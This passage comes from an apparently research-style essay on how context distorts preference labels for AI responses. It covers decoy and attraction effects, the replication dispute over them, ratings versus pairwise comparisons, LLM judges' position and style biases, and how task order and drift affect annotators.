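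Tversky's gambles were ordered so that each offered a slightly better chance of winning a smaller prize than the one before. People who ignored the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles would take the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in probability was obvious, so they would take the better chance. They would therefore prefer each gamble to the next but prefer the last to the first. Tversky tested 18 students, selected the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and had them judge each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed it. Because he selected them, the experiment shows that people can choose this way but not how many do.

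A developer could create the same situation by comparing each model only with its predecessor. Suppose each new version writes a little more warmly and is a little less accurate. If judges notice the change in tone but not the small loss of accuracy, they will prefer every version to the one before. After five versions the accumulated errors might be obvious, and judges might prefer the first model to the latest, even though all the old labels would still be correct for the pairs they describe.

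Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute that Tversky's data show intransitive preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), they point out that a person who judges a pair 20 times may not have the same ranking each time. These changes can produce a cycle in the person's choices, just as differences between annotators' rankings can produce one in their combined choices. The researchers therefore tested whether the choices fit some mixture of rankings. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and results from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of the datasets fit such a mixture.

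The reanalysis bears on whether people are irrational, but it is less useful to a developer, because no set of scores can fit a preference cycle, whatever caused it.

### The replication dispute

By 2014 researchers had reported the attraction effect dozens of times, and a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee had found it in many kinds of products. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noted that almost all the published experiments described products as pairs of numbers. A meta-analysis of such experiments could not show what happens when people see or taste the products.

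The clearest of the 38 studies that Frederick and colleagues ran kept the options the same and varied how they were presented. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a riskier 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the riskier gamble in both probability and prize. Adding it raised the riskier gamble's share from 14% to 28% when the probabilities were given in digits, but only from 24% to 26% when they were shown on a shaded wheel.

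They found a sharper contrast when 240 people chose between televisions. Adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a rating, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when sample images replaced the ratings.

In 19 further studies, participants chose between products such as drinks, fruit, films and hotel rooms, based at least partly on taste, pictures or descriptions without numbers. None found a significant attraction effect. Sample sizes ranged from 68 to 681, so some of the studies could easily have missed a modest effect. But in a simple average over the 19 comparisons, the target's share fell by about 6 points, whereas an attraction effect would have raised it. The decoy received about 6% of choices, and the competitor's share barely changed.

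As Debreu would have predicted, the decoy took its share from the option it most resembled, just as the red bus does. IIA still fails, because adding the decoy lowers the odds of choosing the target over the competitor. Frederick and colleagues' results therefore support regularity but don't show that the other options have no influence.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded reliably. That is fewer than expected, given the studies' statistical power, if the effect were as strong as people thought, but more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

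Huber, Payne and Puto argue in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that a decoy has little influence on people who already clearly prefer one of the original options. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) consider this a limitation of the whole literature, which had studied only people who were nearly indifferent between those options. The effect also requires people to notice that the target dominates the decoy.

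This reply is fair for some of the failed replications. In one of them, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and 53% chose grape. A nearly even split can come from people who hardly care about the flavor, or from two groups who care a lot. Adding a second, watered-down cup of grape is unlikely to make someone who loves cherry choose grape. The reply is less convincing for the gambles and televisions, because the effect appeared when the options were described with numbers and disappeared when the same options were shown as pictures. But changing the format can also change how good people think an option is, as Frederick and colleagues acknowledge about their televisions.

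Simonson's reply, *Vices and Virtues of Misguided Replications* (2014), defended the effect mainly for what it reveals about how people form preferences. The effect could be informative in this way even if it were rare in shops. But the validity of stored labels depends on how often the effect occurs, and the critics have better evidence about that.

### Films, scatterplots and diamonds

Later work has mostly supported the critics on natural choices but has made the role of numbers less clear. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett's *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2021) reports no attraction effect in choices between films. But Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments that presented the options as points on a scatterplot. Two, about gyms and bets, gave good evidence of an attraction effect, and the third was inconclusive.

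The attraction effect also appears when options are shown in a scatterplot, so using pictures can't by itself be what removes it. The effect may depend on how easily people can see that one option is better on both attributes. Anyone can see this at a glance in a scatterplot or a table of numbers, but it is much harder to see in photographs of hotel rooms. This explanation fits most of the results but is not settled. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, a 2023 paper on the difference between quantitative and qualitative visual attributes, still describes it as unclear why the effect arises only in particular domains.

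Field evidence is scarce. Simonson and Tversky describe the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which sold a bread maker for $275 and later added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the new model, but sales of the old one nearly doubled. There was no comparison group, so advertising or a growing interest in baking could have contributed to the increase.

Wu and Cosguner provide better evidence in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), a study of diamond sales at a large online jeweler. Some of the jeweler's diamonds were plainly worse deals than others with similar specifications. Wu and Cosguner estimated that buyers noticed this only 11% to 25% of the time, but that when they did, the better diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. They had to infer from sales whether buyers had noticed, so how the overall effect divides between the rate of noticing and the increase in sales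 depends on their model. Online diamonds are also an unusually favorable case for the effect, since sellers list each stone's price, weight and standard grades.

### From products to prose

Prose responses have no such list, so a reader has to judge how accurate, complete and clear each response is, and two readers may disagree. Frederick and colleagues came closest to this situation with orange juice, using verbal descriptions from an earlier study by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart. One juice had a "distinct processed-orange character with slight flavor of fermented oranges", which should make it a convincing decoy. When people saw prices and quality ratings, adding this juice raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. When people saw prices and verbal descriptions but no ratings, the target's share went from 26% to 22%.

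Some participants also turned the descriptions into scores out of 100. Only about 10% scored every juice within ten points of the rating that the original researchers had matched to its description. If people disagree this much about a single sentence, they will often disagree about whether one full response dominates another.

An earlier study by Sen seemed to show an attraction effect with short descriptions of restaurants. Adding a decoy appeared to raise the target's share from 38% to 61%, but Sen had excluded the 18 people who chose the decoy. With them included, the target's share was about 17 out of 46, or 37%, so it had not risen. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the test with 199 people, the share went from 47% to 49%.

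One response can clearly dominate another when the two are nearly identical. For example, two samples from the same model might differ only in an arithmetic error. A judge who notices the error will see that the correct version dominates, and might then rank it above an unrelated response that would otherwise have beaten it (attraction). The error could also make the judge trust both versions less (repulsion). Frederick and colleagues suggest that repulsion may be more common than attraction when options are not described numerically, although only one of their studies found a statistically significant case of repulsion.

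Some annotation forms reintroduce numbers by asking annotators to score qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness before making an overall choice. The evidence on whether this brings back the attraction effect is mixed. When people rated the televisions' picture quality before choosing, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. Adding a decoy produced no such gain when people first rated the gambles or the orange juices. A developer who uses these forms for larger sets could easily test for the effect by asking half the annotators to choose first and score afterwards.

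An ordinary pairwise task shows only two responses, so the current set cannot produce the attraction effect or the compromise effect. Both can still occur when a developer extracts pairs from larger rankings. They matter most for close pairs. Simonson's bonus of 0.63 for a middle option would raise a 45% win rate to 61%, but a 95% win rate only to 97%. As models improve and their responses become harder to tell apart, more pairs will be close enough for these effects to decide the label.

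Background contrast can affect ordinary pairs because it requires only an earlier comparison. The replication dispute did not address this effect, since Frederick and colleagues tested decoys, as did Yang and Lynn. The attraction effect disappeared when options were presented in pictures and words, which is a reason to expect a weaker background effect in prose, where the trade-off between length and content is harder to see than dollars per coupon. But people who compare hundreds of responses in a row get far more practice at judging that trade-off than Simonson and Tversky's participants, whose choices shifted by 30 points after a single earlier choice.

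## Experiments that judge the same response alone, in a pair and in a larger set

Adding a third product can change which of two products people choose, and people's preferences can also change when they judge each product alone. Developers who ask annotators to score responses one at a time often convert the scores into preferences, which assumes that individual scores and pairwise comparisons measure the same thing.

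### Options seen together and alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they wanted a used music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both (joint evaluation) would pay more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one (separate evaluation), the intact dictionary got the higher average price. The difference in separate evaluation was weak (p = 0.1), but the change between conditions was highly significant.

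Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. So the cover matters most when people see one dictionary, and the number of entries starts to matter when they can compare it with another dictionary's.

He tested this with job candidates and CD changers. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries and prices that people offered:

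| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $204 | $256 |
| The 5-disc changer, with the usual range of distortion stated | $222 | $222 |
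| The 20-disc changer, with the usual range of distortion stated | $186 | $177 |

The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 70 programs in an obscure computer language was a lot. Distortion figures for CD changers were just as hard to judge until Hsee told some participants that most models fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. The reversal disappeared among those participants. This is good evidence for his explanation, because only the information about the machines had changed.

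Written responses probably have both kinds of attribute. Readers can spot a rude tone in a response they see alone, but may not notice that an important caveat is missing until they see another response that includes it. If every response in an old log omits the caveat, the labels contain almost no evidence about how much judges care about the caveat. A new model that includes it could beat the old ones by far more than the fitted scores predict, even if every old label is stable.

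Hsee and colleagues distinguish the evaluation mode (together or alone) from the evaluation scale (a price, a rating or a choice). Their participants named prices in both modes, so the scale could not have caused the reversal. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that the mode also affected preferences for gambles, whether people chose a gamble or priced it. Studies of annotation formats usually change the mode and the scale at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

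### When ratings contradict rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses individually from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4.

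The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened for about 45% of all pairs. The formats picked opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator, the formats disagreed on 58% of pairs and picked opposite winners for 8.9%. The paper's introduction swaps the two overall disagreement rates, but its detailed results make clear which is which.

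Agreement on 40.6% of pairs is still low, since unrelated labels would agree on about 33% given how often each format produced ties and winners. Different people did the two tasks, so the format is not the only possible cause of the low agreement. Within the comparison task, an annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the annotator or only the majority called a tie.

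In a further test, annotators saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. Like Hsee's design, this kept the scale the same and changed only whether the responses were judged alone or together. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those from the individual ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so large disagreement can occur without a change of scale. But to attribute the disagreement to the presence of the second response, the researchers would also need to know how often two rounds of individual ratings disagree.

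Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one of these problems by having the same people use both formats. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, with two annotators per pair. Each annotator did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled.

| Labels compared | Same result | Opposite winners |
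|---|---|---|
| One person, both formats | 60% | 12% |
| Two people, individual ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two people, direct comparisons | 59% | 19% |

Changing the format altered the result no more often than changing the annotator did. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. This is possible, but a person who compares the same responses twice will also change some answers. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of the 40% disagreement comes from the format.

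They also found that people mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. This may be because each format creates its own difficulties. But with only two annotators per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs look difficult, so a weak overlap is not surprising.

The choice between ratings and comparisons can affect conclusions about models as well as individual labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to select the best of 64 responses to new prompts, and people judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, the selections based on comparison data won 45.1% of the time and those based on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated responses individually, the selections based on ratings led by less than one point. Bansal and colleagues conclude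 that each format favors models trained on the same format. The gap under individual ratings is too small to support that, but a developer who evaluated the models only with ratings would have missed the six-point difference found in direct comparisons.

### Whether comparisons recover a better order

Disagreement between formats does not show which one is more accurate, but researchers can test this if they know the right order in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, created an order by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The 30 realistic tasks included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Fifty-one lawyers took part, and for each task a lawyer either scored three documents against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

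| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments favoring the document meant to be better, ties counted as half | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation looks much stronger than the 66.9% because it pools the lawyers' judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels, so the majority was usually right even though individual lawyers favored the weaker document a third of the time.

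The better documents also tended to be longer. To check how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. The association with length should not all be treated as bias, since a lawyer who covers more exceptions needs more space.

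The result is also specific to these rubrics. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria may have missed much of what separated the documents, and a better rubric might have done better. The lawyers scored three documents for the same task and could remember one while scoring the next, so this is only partly a test of separate evaluation.

Experts on Chinese painting also agreed more on rankings when they compared paintings than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate and compare 150 paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. On a measure where 1 means that all experts give the same ranking, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. Comparisons still scored higher when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Comparisons alone could not show whether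 a painting was good or only better than the others, so the researchers set the scale using ratings on which the experts agreed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that comparisons did not clearly improve agreement between annotators. They had deliberately given vague instructions about what quality meant, whereas the lawyers and art experts already had professional standards. Comparisons may help most when judges share a standard but apply a numerical scale differently.

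### Language models as judges

Comparisons can also draw attention to differences that should not matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. Then they instructed another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and asked the judge again.

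The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on individual scores. The rates were similar for all four judges and all three styles. Every rewrite added a style, so the test cannot separate the effect of style from that of rewording. However, rewording alone would not obviously explain why the two formats differ so much.

Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence that individual scoring doesn't produce few reversals merely because it fails to distinguish responses. They compared responses that broke one or more formatting instructions with responses that followed them all. When the worse response became more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy from individual scores stayed about the same. When responses followed the instructions equally well, a tie was the right answer. Individual scores were tied 85% to 93% of the time, but judges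 called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

The researchers also had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three responses, first A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions both times. When the replaced response came last, swapping C for D reversed the relative ranking of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. The rates were 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first. These reversals look like a direct failure of label stability, since A and B had not changed.

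There is less human evidence on larger sets. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation. Data from public leaderboards also include a three-answer test with related models.

### How often the answer would have changed anyway

Some reversals would happen even if the third response had no influence. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9 in every context, two independent judgments will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. With a probability of 0.96, they will differ about 8% of the time. Stable probabilities could therefore produce reversal rates like those that Tripathi and colleagues found. If their judges ran without randomness, repeating the same call would produce no reversals and this explanation would fail. Researchers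 cannot distinguish these cases from the reversal rate alone, so they need to repeat the original judgment with nothing changed.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Jev classified banking questions, other customer requests and news stories. For each text, the researchers measured the log-odds of the correct label over the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and measured again.

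They ran each option set twice to estimate the noise. If s is the true shift in the log-odds, and the two-option and three-option measurements have independent noise with variances v₂ and v₃, then

average of (observed shift)² = s² + v₂ + v₃.

The squared difference between two runs of the same set averages 2v₂ for pairs and 2v₃ for sets of three. Subtracting half of each squared difference from the squared observed shift therefore leaves s² on average. Without this correction, noise would make the average squared shift positive even if the extra option had no effect.

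The table gives the typical systematic shift on the two customer-service datasets, for texts where both original labels were plausible. The last column gives how often the top choice changed across all the banking questions.

| Added label | Systematic shift in log-odds | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (same call repeated) | – | 1.0% |
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
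| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |

The noise in these shifts was about 0.15 to 0.17, so the dependence is real, but for most added labels it is not much larger than the noise. A shift of 0.3 would lower a probability of 70% to about 63% or raise it to about 76%. Some changes in the top choice may also be harmless, because when the list includes a paraphrase, the model can switch from the wrong label to another wording of it.

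The paraphrase result resembles Debreu's buses. On average, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, and the paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong label it reworded. The odds of the correct label over the original wrong one therefore rose from about 1.9 to 2.7. But Jev did not treat the two wordings as fully interchangeable, because the paraphrase got only about a third of their combined probability.

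A noise baseline makes a reversal rate easier to interpret, but comparing the two can still miss a large change. If a judge's probability of preferring A rises from 50% to 90%, judgments before and after the change will differ half the time, just as often as two judgments made at the original 50%. Researchers who measure the probabilities, as Rajput and colleagues did, can detect such a change.

### Which judgment should count

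Comparing options sometimes reveals something important that people miss when they judge one option alone. Hsee (1998) asked people to price a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware and a larger set that contained the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered more for the smaller set, but those who saw both offered more for the larger one. The joint judgment is plainly better, because the larger set included everything in the smaller one. The CD changer results also support this, since people who learned what the distortion figures meant made the same choice alone as in a comparison.

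The argument for judging responses separately is that most users see one response at a time. A slightly more confident tone might decide a close comparison but make no difference to someone who reads either response alone. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether separate or joint judgment is reliable, and there is no reason to assume that either always is.

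A reasonable test is whether users would care about the difference if they knew about it. They would care about a wrong medication dose even if they could not spot it when shown only that response, so a comparison that exposes the error should count for more than two high individual ratings. If both answers are correct and one just sounds a little more assertive, users probably would not care, and the tie from individual ratings seems more accurate.

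The choice of label also depends on what it is meant to predict. A developer who wants to predict votes on a site that shows two responses side by side needs side-by-side judgments, including any superficial preferences they contain. Individual ratings are a closer match for predicting whether users will be satisfied with a single response, though annotators may need a reference answer or a source to check facts.

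Individual scoring can also reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels had almost no effect on the relative scores. But picking the highest-scoring label was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list, even though the choice from the list depended on the other options. More stable labels are therefore not enough reason to prefer a format.

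### What machine judges can show about people

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones, which they cannot do with a person. This makes language models useful as judges for testing experimental designs and estimating noise. Language models also label many preference datasets, and the effect of the comparison set on their judgments matters for those datasets whether or not people show the same effect.

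Model judges are much less useful for estimating how large an effect will be in people. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people and GPT-3.5-Turbo had nearly the same overall rate of disagreement between formats, but GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more ties and fewer opposite winners. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4, like the lawyers, did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but even with comparisons, its ordering of the quality levels had an average correlation of only 0.375 with theirs.

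How researchers set up a machine judge can matter as much as the effect they want to study. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that choices such as the prompt's wording and the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend sampling across prompts, models and repeated runs. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues had models choose between pairs of names. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name presented first 82% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 51% of the time. A study that used only one of these models could reach the wrong conclusion about the other, and even more easily about people.

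Jev also responded to context differently from people. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed its average probabilities by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas a single earlier choice shifted people's choices between computers by 30 points. Jev also showed no attraction effect when the added label resembled the wrong one, although that label was not a clearly inferior decoy of the kind used with consumers. Its insensitivity to other questions comes from how the system handles a call, so it gives no reason to expect the same from an annotator who has just read twenty other responses.

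## Effects of task order and earlier judgments on annotators

An annotator's earlier tasks can change which of two responses they choose. Most of the evidence comes from people who rated or classified single items. There seem to be no experiments that vary the earlier comparisons and then measure choices between two AI responses, so any estimate of the effect on pairwise labels is an extrapolation.

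### How an earlier task can affect the next label

In a contrast effect, an item looks worse after a good one or better after a bad one. Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which the next label moves toward the last one, perhaps because the annotator starts from the previous score and adjusts too little. An annotator's standards or accuracy can also drift over a session with practice or fatigue. A position preference is a tendency to pick the response on one side of the screen, or the one read last, regardless of its content, and it can occur without any earlier task.

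Comparing two responses cancels some of these effects. Suppose an annotator would score two responses 7 and 6, but would score them 5 and 4 after reading an excellent answer. Contrast lowers both scores by 2, so the annotator should still prefer the same response. The earlier task can change the label only if it affects the two responses unequally, as background contrast can. Experiments on ratings therefore probably overstate how much a general shift in standards affects pairwise labels, and they provide little evidence about unequal effects.

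### Runs of labels and ratings

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, searched existing datasets for contrast and assimilation. They modeled each label as

label = constant + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + noise.

If annotators judge every item on its merits, β₁ is zero. Assimilation makes it positive, while either contrast or the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of one answer must soon end) makes it negative.

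For tasks with two possible answers, the researchers modeled the log-odds with similar terms. One task asked which of two events happened first, which is close in form to a pairwise comparison, although it has a right answer. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, β₁ was −0.57. With that value, a worker who would choose an answer 50% of the time after choosing the other one would choose it only 36% of the time after choosing that same answer. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, the same calculation gives 46%. Annotators who behaved like this when comparing AI responses would switch between left and right too often. Their labels would be less reliable, but the errors would favor neither model if the developer assigned responses to sides at random.

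Ratings of machine translations showed assimilation instead. For reliable workers β₁ was only 0.03, and it shrank over a batch of 100 items, possibly because workers were getting used to the scale. In a simpler comparison, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after one the worker had rated in the top third than after one rated in the bottom third. Those thirds typically differ by about 2.2 standard deviations, which implies a larger β₁ of about 0.08. The estimate of 0.03 is probably too low, because the model treated the workers' average score as the correct one. All the workers saw the translations in the same order, so the average included the bias they shared, and averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12.

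### Contrast in hate speech labels and review scores

Order had a larger effect when researchers arranged it on purpose. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving labeling through social science insights*, studied people who labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), describe an experiment with 1,007 annotators and 20 tweets. Annotators labeled the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets, but 33% after more hateful ones.

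Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, also found a contrast effect. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 annotators scored how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. People who started with the most positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who started with the most negative gave higher ones. The researchers treated the average score from people who saw the reviews in random orders as correct. By that standard, errors were 19% larger over the first five reviews than over the last five.

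The researchers then added three warm-up reviews at the start of the task. Average error, excluding the rounding error that whole-number scores make unavoidable, was 0.58 points without a warm-up, 0.54 with randomly chosen reviews and 0.47 with reviews that followed rules learned from earlier sessions. One rule was to avoid an extreme first review. The rules came from food reviews but also worked for hotel reviews.

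In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), an annotator described a contrast effect in their own ratings. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. When two annotators rated 250 of the texts again four months later, their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 and 0.42. The researchers had chosen most of these texts because the first ratings conflicted, so such ratings are generally more stable than these correlations suggest.

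### Question order and drift

The order of questions about a single item can also matter. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labeling task, all covering the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
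| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators found less hate speech when they had already answered the question about offensive language. Kern and colleagues cite a bigger difference from the 2022 experiment, where the share of hate speech was 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The design caused part of that drop, because annotators who started with the offensive language question saw the hate speech question only if they had answered yes.

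Kern and colleagues also trained a language model on the labels from each layout. The models differed in accuracy, but training on a layout's labels gave no advantage in predicting test labels from that layout. The layout changed how often annotators said yes, but the models do not seem to have learned a separate notion of hate speech from each layout.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found, in the same data, that annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but all 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the data cannot separate fatigue from contrast or assimilation.

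The evidence for the trend is also weaker than it looks. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but the labels may not be independent, because 15 people labeled each tweet at the same point in the batch. If two people's labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors are about 2.3 times as large. The trend for offensive language would still be statistically clear with these larger errors, but the trend for hate speech would not.

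Averages can hide larger changes in individuals. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labeled 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person's accuracy rose over the first images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then fell in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked this person to illustrate drift, so the case doesn't show how common drift is.

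An annotator's standards can also change between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled contrasting phrases in research papers, and one of the possible labels was "annoying". For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch.

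### Position preference in labels on AI responses

Position can strongly influence people's choices when the options are otherwise identical. In a classic experiment that Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The effect looks much smaller in preference data, where the AI responses being compared usually differ. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points, a shift of about 0.1 in log-odds for an evenly matched pair. The paper suggests that the response people read last may make a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, tested position directly by repeating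 10% of comparisons with the two responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same, so any position preference was likely small.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. The result for people is weak evidence that order didn't affect them, because if researchers shuffled the stored responses after people voted, the rate would be about 50% even if voters favored one position.

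Randomizing which response appears first removes most of the distortion caused by position preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B on the merits, and appearing second multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by 1.5. A then wins 78% of the time when it appears second and 61% when it appears first. The average is 69%, close to the 70% expected without a position preference.

### What random order repairs and what it leaves

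Mathur and colleagues recommend that each annotator get a separate random order. To see what this achieves, suppose annotators choose a long answer over a short one 65% of the time after reading padded answers, but 45% of the time after reading concise ones. Of the other tasks in the pool, 80% involve padded answers. If every annotator sees the pair at the same point in the same sequence, the long answer's measured share settles at either 65% or 45%, however many people take part. With separate random orders, it settles at

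0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61%.

The influence of earlier tasks is now a small amount of noise. A single label has a variance of 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, and the difference between contexts contributes only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064 of that, or less than 3%. This noise averages out over many labels, but in a log with one label per pair, each label still comes from a single context.

The 61% also depends on the pool of tasks. If newer models write more concisely and padded answers fall to 20% of the pool, the long answer's share becomes 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 45% = 49%. The majority now prefers the shorter answer, even though the pair is the same, annotators respond to each context as before, and task order is still random. No experiment has measured a reversal like this in preference labels. It would require earlier tasks to have a fairly strong, unequal effect on how annotators judge the two responses.

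Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about annotators' stress and other mental states. Unlike independent fluctuations around a stable preference, a lasting change that pushes many annotators in the same direction does not average out. They offer this as a hypothesis and present no data. It would be hard to test on existing logs, which usually don't record how long annotators had been working.

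Random order within a batch doesn't make separate batches comparable. The annotator who found phrases more annoying on the second day applied the new standard to the whole batch, so the change affected comparisons within the batch less than the absolute rate. But if a developer has the old model's responses rated on Monday and the new model's on Tuesday, a change in the annotator looks like a difference between the models. Mixing both models' responses into each batch avoids this. Giving annotators the same warm-up items before every batch, as Toker and colleagues did, would at least let them start each batch from the same point, though its influence probably fades as they read on.

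### Random instability and choice blindness

Some labels would change even if the context did not. Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer A, but a fraction s of all labels flip at random. The recorded share for A is then

0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2s).

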